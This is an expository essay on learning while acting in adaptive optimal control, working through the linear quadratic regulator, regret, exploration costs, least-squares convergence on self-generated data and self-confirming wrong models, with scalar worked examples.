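# Learning while acting in optimal control: what exploration costs, and whether AI systems pay it too

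## Controlling a system while learning how it behaves

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering in which the controller has to learn how a system behaves while controlling it. A ship's autopilot is a typical case. How strongly a tanker responds to the rudder depends on its load and speed, so the autopilot has to work out the response from the headings it records as it steers. Each rudder order both moves the ship and adds to the record. Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as part of reinforcement learning, the term that Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use for sequential decision making with unknown dynamics.

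The simplest approach is a loop of four steps, which an agent (the controller, whatever form it takes) repeats for as long as it runs:

1. Estimate: fit a model of the system to all the data so far.
2. Compute a gain: find the feedback rule that would be optimal if the fitted model were exactly right.
3. Act: observe the present state and apply the input that follows from the rule.
4. Record: add the resulting state to the data.

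### The linear quadratic regulator

Most of the theory concerns one family of systems, because in that family step 2 has an exact solution. The state x(t) is what the agent observes in period t, such as a heading error and a rate of turn. The input u(t) is what it chooses, and the noise w(t) is a random disturbance that it neither controls nor foresees. The next state is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

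The agent does not know the dynamics, which are the matrices A and B that determine how the next state depends on the current state and the input.

Each period also has a cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q weights deviations of the state from zero and R weights the effort of correcting them. The cost is quadratic, so doubling a deviation quadruples its cost. Hardt and Recht stress that engineers design such costs, partly to make the problem tractable. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem is to minimise the long-run average of this cost.

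For an agent that knows A and B, the best rule is to set the input in fixed proportion to the state, u = −Kx, where the matrix K is called the gain. Substituting this input into the dynamics gives x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + w(t). The matrix A − BK is called the closed loop, and it governs how the state evolves under this controller. If all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the effect of each disturbance dies away, so the system is stable and K is called a stabilising controller. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude, the state grows without bound.

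The optimal gain comes from the Riccati equation, a fixed-point equation for a matrix P:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA.

P prices the future. Starting from state x instead of from zero adds xᵀPx to the total cost of all periods to come. Of the possible solutions, the relevant one is the P that makes the closed loop stable, and Hardt and Recht note that standard linear algebra finds it easily. (Some authors write u = Kx and put the minus sign inside K, which describes the same controller.)

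### A scalar example

With a single state and a single input the matrices become ordinary numbers, and one can do the whole calculation by hand. Take

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

with a = b = 1, both cost weights equal to 1, and noise of mean zero and variance 1. Without control this is a random walk. The state keeps whatever value it has, each disturbance adds to it, and its variance rises by 1 every period, so doing nothing has no finite average cost.

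Suppose that being in state x costs P x² more, over the whole future, than being in state 0. Choosing u costs x² + u² now and leaves the system at x + u + w, from where the expected future cost is P(x + u)² + P, the last term being the contribution of the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[P/(1 + P)] x, so the gain is K = P/(1 + P). With this input the terms in x² add up to [1 + P/(1 + P)] x², which has to equal P x². Hence P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or

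P² = P + 1.

The positive root is P = 1.618, the golden ratio. Since 1 + P = P², the gain is K = 1/P = 0.618, and the closed loop is a − bK = 0.382. Each period's noise adds P × 1 to the expected cost, so the average cost is 1.618 per period. A direct calculation gives the same average cost. With a closed loop of 0.382, the variance of the state is 1/(1 − 0.382²) = 1.171, and multiplying this by 1 + K² = 1.382 gives 1.618.

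The golden ratio in this solution is exact. In 1972, McCausland's *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* solved the same system without noise, over a fixed number of periods and with the final state required to be zero. The best first gains for horizons of one, two, three and four periods are 1, 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21, all ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. The last is about 0.619, already close to the reciprocal of the golden ratio, 0.618. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) extended this to other weights. If the input weight is r instead of 1, its formula gives P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2 and K = 1/P. A larger r penalises control effort more heavily and so lowers the gain, which falls to 0.5 at r = 2. As r shrinks towards zero, the gain approaches 1, and the control input approaches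 the size needed to cancel the whole deviation in one move. Engineers call that limiting case minimum variance control.

The important quantity for a learner is how much using the wrong gain raises the average cost. In the example, a fixed gain k gives an average cost of (1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²) for any k between 0 and 2, and the average is not finite outside that range.

| Gain k | Closed loop 1 − k | Average cost per period |
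|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.33 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 24.3 |
| 2 or more | −1 or beyond | no finite value |

The cost changes little near the optimal gain, where an error of a fifth in the gain adds about 3 per cent. As the gain approaches the edge of stability, the cost rises without limit.

### Acting on an estimate

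An agent that does not know a and b has to estimate them, usually by least squares. It chooses the pair of numbers that minimises the sum, over all recorded periods, of the squared prediction error (x(s+1) − a x(s) − b u(s))². Many algorithms add a small penalty on large estimates, which keeps the answer well defined when there is little data. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) sets out a recursive version that avoids redoing the whole fit each time. The new estimate is the old one plus a correction proportional to the latest prediction error.

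Once the agent has an estimate of the dynamics, it solves the Riccati equation as though the estimate were correct, an approach called certainty equivalence. Hardt and Recht trace the idea to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s. In a related problem, the agent knows the dynamics but sees the state only through noisy measurements. Treating the best estimate of the state as the true state is then exactly optimal if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. This result does not carry over to unknown dynamics, because the agent's inputs then affect how much it will later know.

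Suppose that, on one pass through the loop, the agent correctly estimates a as 1 but estimates b as 0.5, half its true value. It then computes a gain of 0.781 instead of 0.618. From a state of 2, it applies an input of −1.56 and expects the next state to be near 1.22. The true next state is near 0.44, give or take the noise. The agent records the result, and its next estimates change. If it had kept the wrong gain for ever, its average cost would have been 1.69, about 4.5 per cent above the optimum. So a large error in the model can do little harm to the control, at least for errors in some directions.

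### Regret

Theorists compare learning agents by their regret. Regret over T periods is the total cost the agent incurs minus the cost of the best controller that knows the dynamics. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, write it as the sum of c(t) − J, where c(t) is the cost in period t and J is the optimal long-run average cost, 1.618 in the example. An agent stuck at a gain of 1 averages a cost of 2.00 per period, so its expected regret grows by 0.382 every period, reaching about 382 after a thousand. If the agent keeps improving, its excess cost per period shrinks, total regret grows more slowly than T, and the average cost approaches the optimum.

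Because noise makes every run different, a theorem about regret has to specify which definition it uses. Vignola and colleagues point out that realised regret has a standard deviation of order √T even under the optimal controller, so claims about very slow growth make sense only for expected regret. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) also uses expected regret. Other authors compare the agent with an optimal controller that faces the same disturbances, which cancels most of the luck. *Regret Analysis* (2025) instead compares the agent with the single fixed parameter choice that would have been best in hindsight, a common benchmark in online learning.

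Hardt and Recht warn that regret is always relative to a comparison policy, so low regret is no evidence of good control if that policy is poor. In LQR the comparison policy is the true optimum, but only for the cost function the designer wrote down, so regret doesn't reflect anything important that the function omits.

### From dual control to regret bounds

Adaptive control grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft met too wide a range of flying conditions for constant gains, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021). Around 1960 the Soviet theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, the idea that a good input has to probe the system as well as steer it cautiously. The ideal mixture can be calculated in principle, but in practice this requires what Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*,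 called "exorbitant calculations".

The self-tuning regulator was a practical alternative that did not deliberately probe the system. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, combined a least-squares estimator with a minimum variance controller. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the one an engineer would have computed from the true parameters. They found this somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimate is biased in their setting. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of FORTRAN. In 1975, Åström listed among its applications a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker whose adaptive autopilot had been running for more than a year.

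That theorem is conditional, and it doesn't describe how the system behaves before convergence. Over the next two decades, researchers proved stability and later developed methods for handling disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) returned to the finite-time question in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, where they proved what they believed was the first regret bound for LQR, growing roughly as √T. Many papers have since refined that result. In a review of this work, Fisher and Annaswamy object that much of it is still hard to use on a physical system, because the algorithms need a stabilising controller from the start, rely on exploration that safety or actuator limits may forbid, or require too much computation.

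### What "exploration cost" can mean

Exploration means choosing inputs partly for the information they yield. People who call it costly may mean that it raises the running cost, causes large swings in the state while the estimates are poor, or breaches a limit that the system must never cross. Whether exploration is costly depends on which of these is meant, and a proof about one need not settle the others.

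Regret most naturally measures running cost. When the agent uses a slightly wrong gain or disturbs the system on purpose, its cost per period is somewhat above 1.618 for a while. In a paper mill, this extra cost is wasted material. It need not endanger anyone, and it may well pay for itself.

Excursions come from estimates bad enough to destabilise the system. Suppose the agent in the scalar example gets the sign of b wrong and believes it to be −0.5. Its gain is then −0.781, so every correction pushes the wrong way and the true closed-loop coefficient is 1.781. Over ten periods, a deviation grows more than 300-fold. Good data soon correct such an error, but the damage may be done by then. Vignola and colleagues note that these rare failures can be very costly and that a bound on expected regret has to account for them, whereas a high-probability bound can leave them out. Even expected regret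 doesn't distinguish rare, large losses from small, steady ones. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an excursion costing 1,000 adds 1 to expected regret, the same as an excess cost of 0.001 in each of a thousand periods.

A limit is a different kind of requirement, because good performance elsewhere doesn't make up for crossing it. Even an agent that has nothing left to learn can cross it. Under the optimal gain, the state in the example has a standard deviation of 1.08, so with Gaussian noise it lies beyond ±3 in about one period out of 180. An engineer who cannot accept that has to add the limit to the problem as a constraint that must hold either always or with a stated probability. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) uses a probabilistic constraint and proves separately that it holds at every time step and that regret stays low.

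### The question in two parts

The first part is whether learning while acting worsens an agent's performance in ways that matter for safety. Low regret is relevant evidence, but excursions and breaches need to be assessed separately.

The second part is whether the agent's guarantees hold when its actions shape its data. *Regret Analysis* contrasts this with ordinary online regression, where the inputs to the fit do not depend on earlier estimates. In adaptive control, the estimate determines the gain, the gain determines the input, and the input affects what the next observation can reveal, so an early mistake can affect the data needed to correct it. A and B stay fixed in LQR, but where a system includes people who respond to the policy, the agent's actions may also change the dynamics and make a previously accurate estimate wrong.

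## Why least squares works on data the agent produces itself

Least squares can converge to the true values even when the agent's earlier estimates have shaped the data, as long as the data keep providing information about every unknown. The standard textbook argument does not cover such data, so convergence needs a different justification.

### What one observation does

Let z(t) be the state and input of period t stacked into one vector, and let Θ be the matrices A and B side by side. The dynamics are then x(t+1) = Θ z(t) + w(t). The agent keeps a running sum of outer products over all periods s before t,

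V(t) = λI + Σ z(s) z(s)ᵀ,

which engineers call the information matrix. With a starting guess Θ̂(0), the least-squares estimate is

Θ̂(t) = [λΘ̂(0) + Σ x(s+1) z(s)ᵀ] V(t)⁻¹.

The small penalty has weight λ. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* that this penalty has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting guess, with variance σ²/λ for each entry, where σ² is the noise variance.

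In the recursive form, which Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, also use, the agent computes the prediction error e(t) = x(t+1) − Θ̂(t) z(t) and updates

Θ̂(t+1) = Θ̂(t) + e(t) z(t)ᵀ V(t)⁻¹ / [1 + z(t)ᵀ V(t)⁻¹ z(t)],

V(t+1) = V(t) + z(t) z(t)ᵀ.

An error of a given size changes the estimate a lot if z(t) points in a direction about which V(t) contains little information, and hardly at all if the agent has already observed that direction many times.

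Take the agent in the scalar example that estimated b as 0.5 instead of 1 and, from a state of 2, expected to reach 1.22. Suppose V is the identity matrix and the noise is zero, so the next state is 0.44. The prediction error is −0.78, and the update gives a = 0.79 and b = 0.66. The estimate of b improves, but the estimate of a, which was exactly right, gets worse.

This happens because, with a gain of 0.781, the observation carries information only about the closed loop, a − 0.781b, and not because of a fault in the formula. The estimate of that combination has moved from 0.61 to 0.27, close to its true value of 0.22. The eigenvalues of V have gone from 1 and 1 to 7.44 and 1, so all the new information lies along z. To tell a and b apart, the agent needs an observation with a different ratio of input to state. Here it will get one, because the new estimate implies a gain of 0.49. But once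 the estimates settle, the gain settles too, and the ratio stops changing.

### Why the data are not independent

In the textbook case, the regressors (here the vectors z) are fixed in advance, or at least independent of the noise. The estimation error is then a weighted average of independent disturbances, with weights that don't depend on those disturbances.

An adaptive controller breaks this condition at once, because each disturbance feeds into the later estimates and so leaves traces in every later regressor.

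Such dependence can make data misleading. Suppose someone records tosses of a fair coin and stops as soon as heads lead by two standard deviations. The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that this will eventually happen. The record will then look like evidence of a biased coin, because the decision to record each toss depended on the tosses before it.

*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states that dividing a sum of independent, symmetric random terms by the square root of the sum of their squares gives a ratio that exceeds u with probability at most exp(−u²/2), whatever the sizes of the terms. The paper also states that this guarantee fails if the size of each term may depend on the signs of earlier ones.

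### The martingale argument

Substituting the true dynamics into the estimator shows where its error comes from:

Θ̂(t) − Θ = [Σ w(s) z(s)ᵀ] V(t)⁻¹ + λ[Θ̂(0) − Θ] V(t)⁻¹.

The second term is the leftover effect of the starting guess, and it fades as V grows. The first contains the noise.

Least squares works here because, within each period, the agent observes x(s) and chooses u(s) before the disturbance w(s) arrives. So z(s) may depend in any way on earlier noise, but not on w(s). If the noise has mean zero given everything that came before it, then so does the product w(s) z(s)ᵀ. A sum of such terms is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value.

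The martingale terms z(t)w(t) are uncorrelated even when they are dependent. For two periods s < t, the agent knows w(s), z(s) and z(t) before w(t) arrives, and w(t) averages to zero given all of them, so the expected product of the two terms is zero. With one unknown, the variance of the sum of these terms is therefore σ² times the expected value of V, the sum of squared regressors. The typical size of the sum of the terms is roughly proportional to √V, and dividing by V leaves an error roughly proportional to 1/√V.

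In the matrix case, *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2023) splits the error into two factors. The first is the noise sum multiplied by V^(−1/2), which often stays at nearly the same scale however long the agent runs. The second is V^(−1/2) itself, so the smallest eigenvalue of V determines how fast the agent learns the combination of parameters it knows least well.

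The rough argument has a gap because V is random and depends on the same noise as the sum, and the coin recorder exploits this gap. Closing it introduces a logarithm into the bound.

### The Lai-Wei condition

The classical proofs assumed that V(t)/t converges to an invertible matrix, meaning that information about every parameter accumulates in proportion to time. Hu and Ljung recount that researchers in the 1970s generally believed a much weaker condition would be enough: that the smallest eigenvalue of V(t) goes to infinity. Ljung had proved this in 1976 for a finite list of candidate parameter values, and several people tried to extend the proof to a continuous range.

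The extension is false. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, established what is still the standard condition. The smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix has to go to infinity, and it has to do so faster than the logarithm of the largest:

log(largest eigenvalue) / (smallest eigenvalue) → 0.

The estimates then converge to the true parameters with probability one, and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as this ratio. Christopeit and Massmann (2013) state the conditions in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning*. Given the past, the noise must have mean zero and a bounded moment of some order above 2, and the regressors at each step must be determined before that step's noise occurs. If only the conditional variance is bounded, the logarithm in the ratio must be raised to a power slightly above 1.

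This allows very uneven data. If the largest eigenvalue is a million, its logarithm is about 14, so the agent can have thousands of times more information about one direction than another and still eventually learn both. The requirement is stricter when the state grows exponentially, because the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to time, and information about the weakest direction must grow faster than that.

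Lai and Wei called their condition "in some sense the weakest possible" and gave an example in which a marginal violation makes the estimates inconsistent. But violations don't always have this effect. Christopeit and Massmann study an economic model in which an outcome depends on people's forecast of it, and people revise the forecast by a shrinking fraction of their latest error. As the forecast settles, the regressor almost stops varying. For some parameter values, the ratio above then tends to a positive constant instead of zero, but the least squares estimates still converge to the true values. So Hu and Ljung overstate the condition when they call it necessary, though it is sufficient.

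A Bayesian argument needs no logarithm. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the agent's remaining uncertainty about each row of Θ has covariance σ²V(t)⁻¹ however it chose its inputs, because choosing an input from existing data adds no information about Θ. The expected squared error therefore goes to zero whenever the smallest eigenvalue of V(t) goes to infinity. *Consistency in Least Squares Estimation* (Rootzén and Sternby, 1984) gives conditions for consistency in this sense without assuming that the closed loop is stable or that the feedback has any particular structure. Such results average over the prior, so the estimates can still fail to converge on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero.

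Not every method that learns from feedback tolerates uneven data as well as least squares does. A stochastic gradient method, a relative of the optimisers that train neural networks, divides its update by a single number, the accumulated size r of the regressors, where least squares multiplies by the matrix V(t)⁻¹. *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm* (Yao and Zhang, 2025) compares the two through the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Least squares converges if this ratio grows more slowly than r/log r. For the gradient method, earlier work had proved convergence only up to a growth rate of (log r)^(1/3) and had constructed examples where it fails at rates just above log r. Yao and Zhang proved convergence for every power of log r below 1, which nearly closes a question open since the 1980s. When r is a million,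 r/log r is about 72,000 and log r is about 14, although these are limits on growth rates, not thresholds for a given sample.

### How fast information accumulates

Engineers call inputs persistently exciting when information in every direction grows in proportion to time. The Lai-Wei condition requires some excitation, but much less than that.

If the agent in the scalar example keeps its gain fixed at 0.618 and adds nothing to the input, every regressor is a multiple of (1, −0.618). All the information then lies along one line, and the smallest eigenvalue stays at its starting value. Suppose instead that the agent adds independent random noise to its input, with variance t^(−1/2) in period t. Although this noise shrinks, its variances add up to about 2√T over T periods, and the smallest eigenvalue grows at the same rate. The table gives approximate values after 10,000 periods, starting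 from V equal to the identity. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate in the direction the agent knows least about.

| Noise added to the input | Smallest eigenvalue | After 10,000 periods | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | constant | 1 | no improvement |
| Variance t^(−1/2) | about 1.45 √T | 145 | 0.083 |
| Variance 1 throughout | about 0.65 T | 6,500 | 0.012 |

The largest eigenvalue is about 16,000 in the first two rows, so its logarithm is just under 10. Without added noise, the Lai-Wei ratio is therefore almost 10 and rising, compared with 0.07 and falling with the shrinking noise.

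Wang and Janson (2021), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, proved the corresponding result for an agent that re-estimates the dynamics and recomputes its gain in every period. The variance of their exploration noise is t^(−1/2) times a power of log t, and their proof needs the logarithmic factor. The error in the closed loop A − BK shrinks like T^(−1/2), the usual rate for independent data, but the error in B alone shrinks only like T^(−1/4), apart from logarithms. In 1,000 simulated runs of a stable system, the fitted exponents were about −0.5 for A − BK and −0.2 for B.

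The closed loop is easy to learn because the system's own noise keeps moving the state, and each movement provides data on how the state evolves under feedback. Learning B separately requires inputs that depart from the feedback rule. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, show that with n states and m inputs, the squared error falls as 1/t in the n² dimensions of the parameter space that correspond to the closed loop, and as 1/√t in the other nm.

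### A confidence bound for finite time

Convergence in the limit is little use to an agent that has to act today. For that it needs a region that contains the true parameters with a stated probability. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, supplied the tool that most later work uses. Bartos and colleagues give a current version for LQR. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every period t at once,

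‖Θ̂(t) − Θ‖_V(t) ≤ σ √( 2n log[ (n/δ) √(det V(t) / det V(0)) ] ) + 1/√λ.

The left side is the estimation error measured in units of information, which is why the bound is called "self-normalised". The subscript V(t) means an error counts heavily in directions the agent has explored well and lightly in the others. The bound confines Θ to an ellipsoid around the estimate. For a single state, the ellipsoid's half-width along each eigenvector of V(t) is the right-hand side divided by the square root of the eigenvalue.

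On the right, σ is the scale of the noise and n is the number of states. The failure probability δ is inside the logarithm, so making it much smaller loosens the bound only slightly. The ratio of determinants measures how much the information has grown since the start, and it appears in the bound because the data can depend on past noise. Each observation multiplies det V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z, and if the regressors are bounded, the logarithm of the ratio grows no faster than log t. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the log t factor cannot be removed entirely. The final term, 1/√λ, allows for error in the starting guess, which Bartos and colleagues assume is within 1/λ of the truth.

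The proof can be read as a betting argument. For any fixed direction, a gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets that the noise sum will drift that way. The noise is unpredictable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Nobody knows in advance which direction would win the most, so the gambler splits the stake over all directions with Gaussian weights, and averaging the resulting wealth produces the determinants in the bound. Because this wealth is never negative and has a mean of at most 1, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. This remains true if the gambler may stop at any moment, so the agent can check the bound every period without invalidating it.

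In the scalar example with shrinking input noise, T = 10,000, σ = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 5.5. The half-width of the ellipsoid is 0.04 in the well-estimated direction and 0.46 in the other, so the bound still leaves wide uncertainty about b after 10,000 periods.

Part of that width comes from the bound being conservative. Wang and Janson showed that for their algorithm the ordinary textbook confidence region, computed as if the data were independent, has exactly the right coverage in the limit. In the example, it is less than half as wide as the self-normalised region. It works because, with enough added noise, the information matrix grows in an increasingly predictable way, so the agent's choices can no longer steer it as the coin recorder did. The self-normalised bound also covers agents whose data are less orderly, and it holds for finite amounts of data.

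The bound needs a positive V(0), which sets a scale for the problem. Chen and colleagues proved that with one unknown coefficient, a bound of order log T holds whatever the scale of the regressors. With two or more, as in the scalar example with its a and b, they proved that no useful bound without such a scale can cover every way the regressors might depend on past noise. They recover a scale-free bound under an extra condition that stops the regressors from concentrating too sharply.

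### Shifted inputs and a shifted law

The agent's behaviour changes which states and inputs appear in the data. A cautious autopilot records small rudder angles and an aggressive one records large angles, but the ship responds to a given angle in the same way under either. In symbols, the distribution of z(t) depends on everything the agent has done, while the distribution of x(t+1) given z(t) stays the same.

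Statisticians studying other kinds of prediction draw the same distinction. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) treats the case in which a model fitted to past experiments proposes the next molecules to test. The proposals depend on the training data, but the relation between a molecule and its measured property does not. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many rounds, so that each new input may depend on all the data before it. It adapts conformal prediction, a method for putting intervals around predictions that normally assumes the order of the data carries no information. The adapted method reweights past data according to how likely the agent was to choose each input. It works when agents pick their own data because the selection rule is known and the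 relation between input and outcome is fixed.

Least squares needs no such weights if the linear model is right, because A and B are the same for all states and inputs. But a shift in inputs still affects how precise the predictions are. After the 10,000 periods in the example, an agent in state 1 that applies its usual input of −0.618 can predict the mean of the next state with a standard error of about 0.009. For an input of +0.618, which it almost never uses, the standard error is 0.087. Accurate predictions under the current policy are therefore weak evidence that the model would predict well under another.

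Least squares can fail when the law governing the system changes. If the ship takes on cargo, or if people change their behaviour in response to the policy, old observations describe a system that no longer exists. The information matrix keeps growing and the confidence ellipsoid keeps shrinking, possibly around the wrong parameter values.

### What the guarantees assume

Least squares therefore needs fixed dynamics, and the true system must also belong to the class of models that the agent fits. Suppose the response to an input u is u − 0.1u³, because the rudder loses force at large angles. An agent that only uses inputs of ±0.5 will estimate b at 0.975, and one that only uses ±2 will estimate it at 0.6. Each estimate gives the best straight line for that agent's data. When the model is wrong, changing the inputs changes the estimate even if the law stays the same, so a fixed law protects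 the agent much less from error.

Finally, the noise must be unpredictable given the past. A steady crosswind on a ship violates this condition. Today's input reacts to yesterday's wind pushing the ship off course, and today's wind resembles yesterday's, so the input is correlated with a disturbance it should be independent of. More data do not remove the resulting bias. The finite-time bound also needs noise with thin, Gaussian-like tails, although *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives confidence ellipsoids for online regression under weaker conditions.

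Hu and Ljung showed that least squares estimates still converge when an unstructured disturbance is added to unpredictable noise, provided the sum of the squared disturbances grows more slowly than the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. In one of their simulations, the estimates converged despite a constant disturbance twice the standard deviation of the noise, because the input grew steadily more variable. An agent that explores sparingly can tolerate much less disturbance. In the scalar example, a constant disturbance of only 0.1 gives a sum of squares of 100 after 10,000 periods, when the smallest eigenvalue is 145. After a million periods the sum is 10,000 and the eigenvalue is about 1,450, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

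An agent can check some of these assumptions as it runs. Wang and Janson construct a region that should contain the next state with, say, 95 per cent probability, and propose treating a state outside it as evidence against fixed linear dynamics. Repeating this test can help detect changes in the system, but it can miss those that affect only states the agent doesn't reach or inputs it doesn't use.

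## How acting on the best estimate can stop the learning

The agent that wrongly estimated b as 0.5 could correct itself because its model predicted a closed loop of 0.61, and the true one was 0.22. But a wrong model can predict the closed loop correctly under the gain that is optimal for that model. The agent then has no reason to change the model or the gain, and it can go on controlling the system badly forever.

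### One closed loop, many models

Under the feedback u = −Kx the next state is (A − BK)x + w, so A and B affect the data only through the closed loop. Take any matrix D of the same size as B. A model with A + DK in place of A and B + D in place of B has exactly the same closed loop, because the terms DK and −DK cancel. No amount of data collected under K can separate it from the truth. With n states and m inputs, D contains nm free numbers. A system with ten states and two inputs has 120 unknown entries, and a fixed gain yields data on 100 combinations of them and nothing on the other 20. *Controller Identifiability* calls such changes in the dynamics invisible directions. (An agent that knows B in advance escapes the problem, since it can work out A from the closed loop.)

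In the scalar example, with true values a = b = 1, suppose the agent believes that a is α and b is β. Under a gain of k this model fits as well as the truth whenever

α − βk = 1 − k.

At k = 0.5, for instance, the pairs (1, 1), (1.5, 2) and (0.55, 0.1) fit the data equally well. Noise doesn't help distinguish them, because it moves the state without changing the ratio of input to state.

This ambiguity need not last. An agent that believed (1.5, 2) would compute a gain of 0.64 instead of 0.5. Under the new gain, its model predicts a closed loop of 0.22, but the true one is 0.36, so new data would soon show the error. The agent gets stuck only if the gain it computes from its model is the same gain that produced the data.

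### A wrong model that its own data confirm

One can find all such models by hand. Write f = α − βk for the closed loop that the agent expects. Its price on the future then satisfies P = 1 + k² + f²P, so P = (1 + k²)/(1 − f²). The agent picks k to minimise k² + P(α − βk)², which gives k = βPf. The data confirm the model if f equals the true closed loop, 1 − k. Substituting this into the other two equations gives

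k²(2 − k) = β(1 − k)(1 + k²).

At β = 1 this reduces to k² + k = 1, so k = 0.618, the correct gain. At β = 2 it reduces to k³ + 2k = 2, so k = 0.771, and the matching belief about a is 1.771. An agent with that model has a cost of 1.68 per period, about 4 per cent above the optimum, and its observations don't reveal the error. At β = 0.1 the agent's model gives the input little effect, so the agent uses a gain of only 0.21. Its cost is 69 per cent above the optimum, and the variance of the state is 2.2 times its value under the optimal controller.

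| Believed b | Believed a | Gain | State variance | Average cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 7.44 | 7.48 | 362% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 6% |
| 1 (true) | 1 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.68 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 18% |
| −0.69 | −1.54 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 168% |

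Underestimating the input's strength can be much worse than overestimating it. However strong the agent believes its input to be, the gain stays below 1 and the excess cost below 24 per cent, as long as it has the sign right. But as the believed strength falls, the gain shrinks roughly like √(β/2) and the state wanders further, so the excess cost can grow without limit.

The agent in the last row has the sign of both numbers wrong. From a state of 2 it applies −3 and expects to reach −1, which is right on average. But it believes that the system would have moved to −3.08 without the input and that the input pushed it up by 2.08. Every gain between 0 and 2 except exactly 1 is optimal for one model that the data collected under that gain confirm. Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, plotted these models for the same system with an input weight of 2 and found the same two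 branches, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative.

### Correct forecasts and poor control

The agent whose estimate is b = 0.1 predicts the next state as accurately as possible, since its only errors are noise. Its predicted cost of 2.73 per period also matches its actual cost. Wang and Janson's check, which looks for states outside a predicted region, would not detect a problem. An engineer who judged controllers by comparing their predicted and actual performance would also approve this one.

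The agent's error is in the cost it predicts for other gains. Under its model, the truly optimal gain of 0.618 would have a cost of 3.11 per period, when the real cost is 1.618, so switching looks worse than keeping its current gain.

The larger variance makes the system less safe. With Gaussian noise, the state lies beyond ±3 in about one period in 16, compared with one in 180 under the optimal gain. The agent's model predicts the higher frequency correctly, but the agent wrongly treats the danger as unavoidable.

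The second problem is more serious and arises when somebody changes the policy. Suppose an operator wants to know what would happen if the controller were switched off for maintenance. With a at 0.81, the model implies that the state would settle down by itself and that its variance would rise only from 2.61 to 2.87. But the uncontrolled system is actually a random walk, so its variance would grow without limit.

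Polderman proved in 1986, in *On the necessity of identifying the true parameter in adaptive LQ control*, that self-confirming errors never make the optimal cost look lower than it is, for any number of states. The cost that the model predicts equals the cost the agent incurs, and no controller can beat the true optimum. An agent stuck in this way is therefore either correct about what control could achieve or too pessimistic.

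### How an agent gets stuck

The existence of such models doesn't prove that a learning agent will end up with one. Polderman (1986), in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space*, showed only that an agent that starts with such a model will keep it: "we will never change our minds about the system parameters". The analysis assumes no noise and doesn't specify an estimator.

The noisy case is easiest to follow when the agent has only two candidate models. Suppose it knows that the true pair is either (1, 1) or the pair from the table with b = 0.1. It starts in state 0 and applies an input of 1. The correct model predicts a next state of 1, and the false one predicts 0.1. If the noise is below −0.45, the result is closer to the false prediction, and the agent adopts the gain of 0.21. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, this happens with a probability of 33 per cent. From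 then on the two models make identical predictions, so their squared errors grow by the same amount each period and the false model's total error stays slightly lower for ever.

In the other 67 per cent of cases, the agent starts with the right gain. The models' predictions then differ, and the evidence tends to favour the true model. But an unlucky run of noise can still put the false model ahead, and once ahead it stays there. The total probability of getting stuck is therefore higher than a third, even though both the experiment and the behaviour that followed looked sensible.

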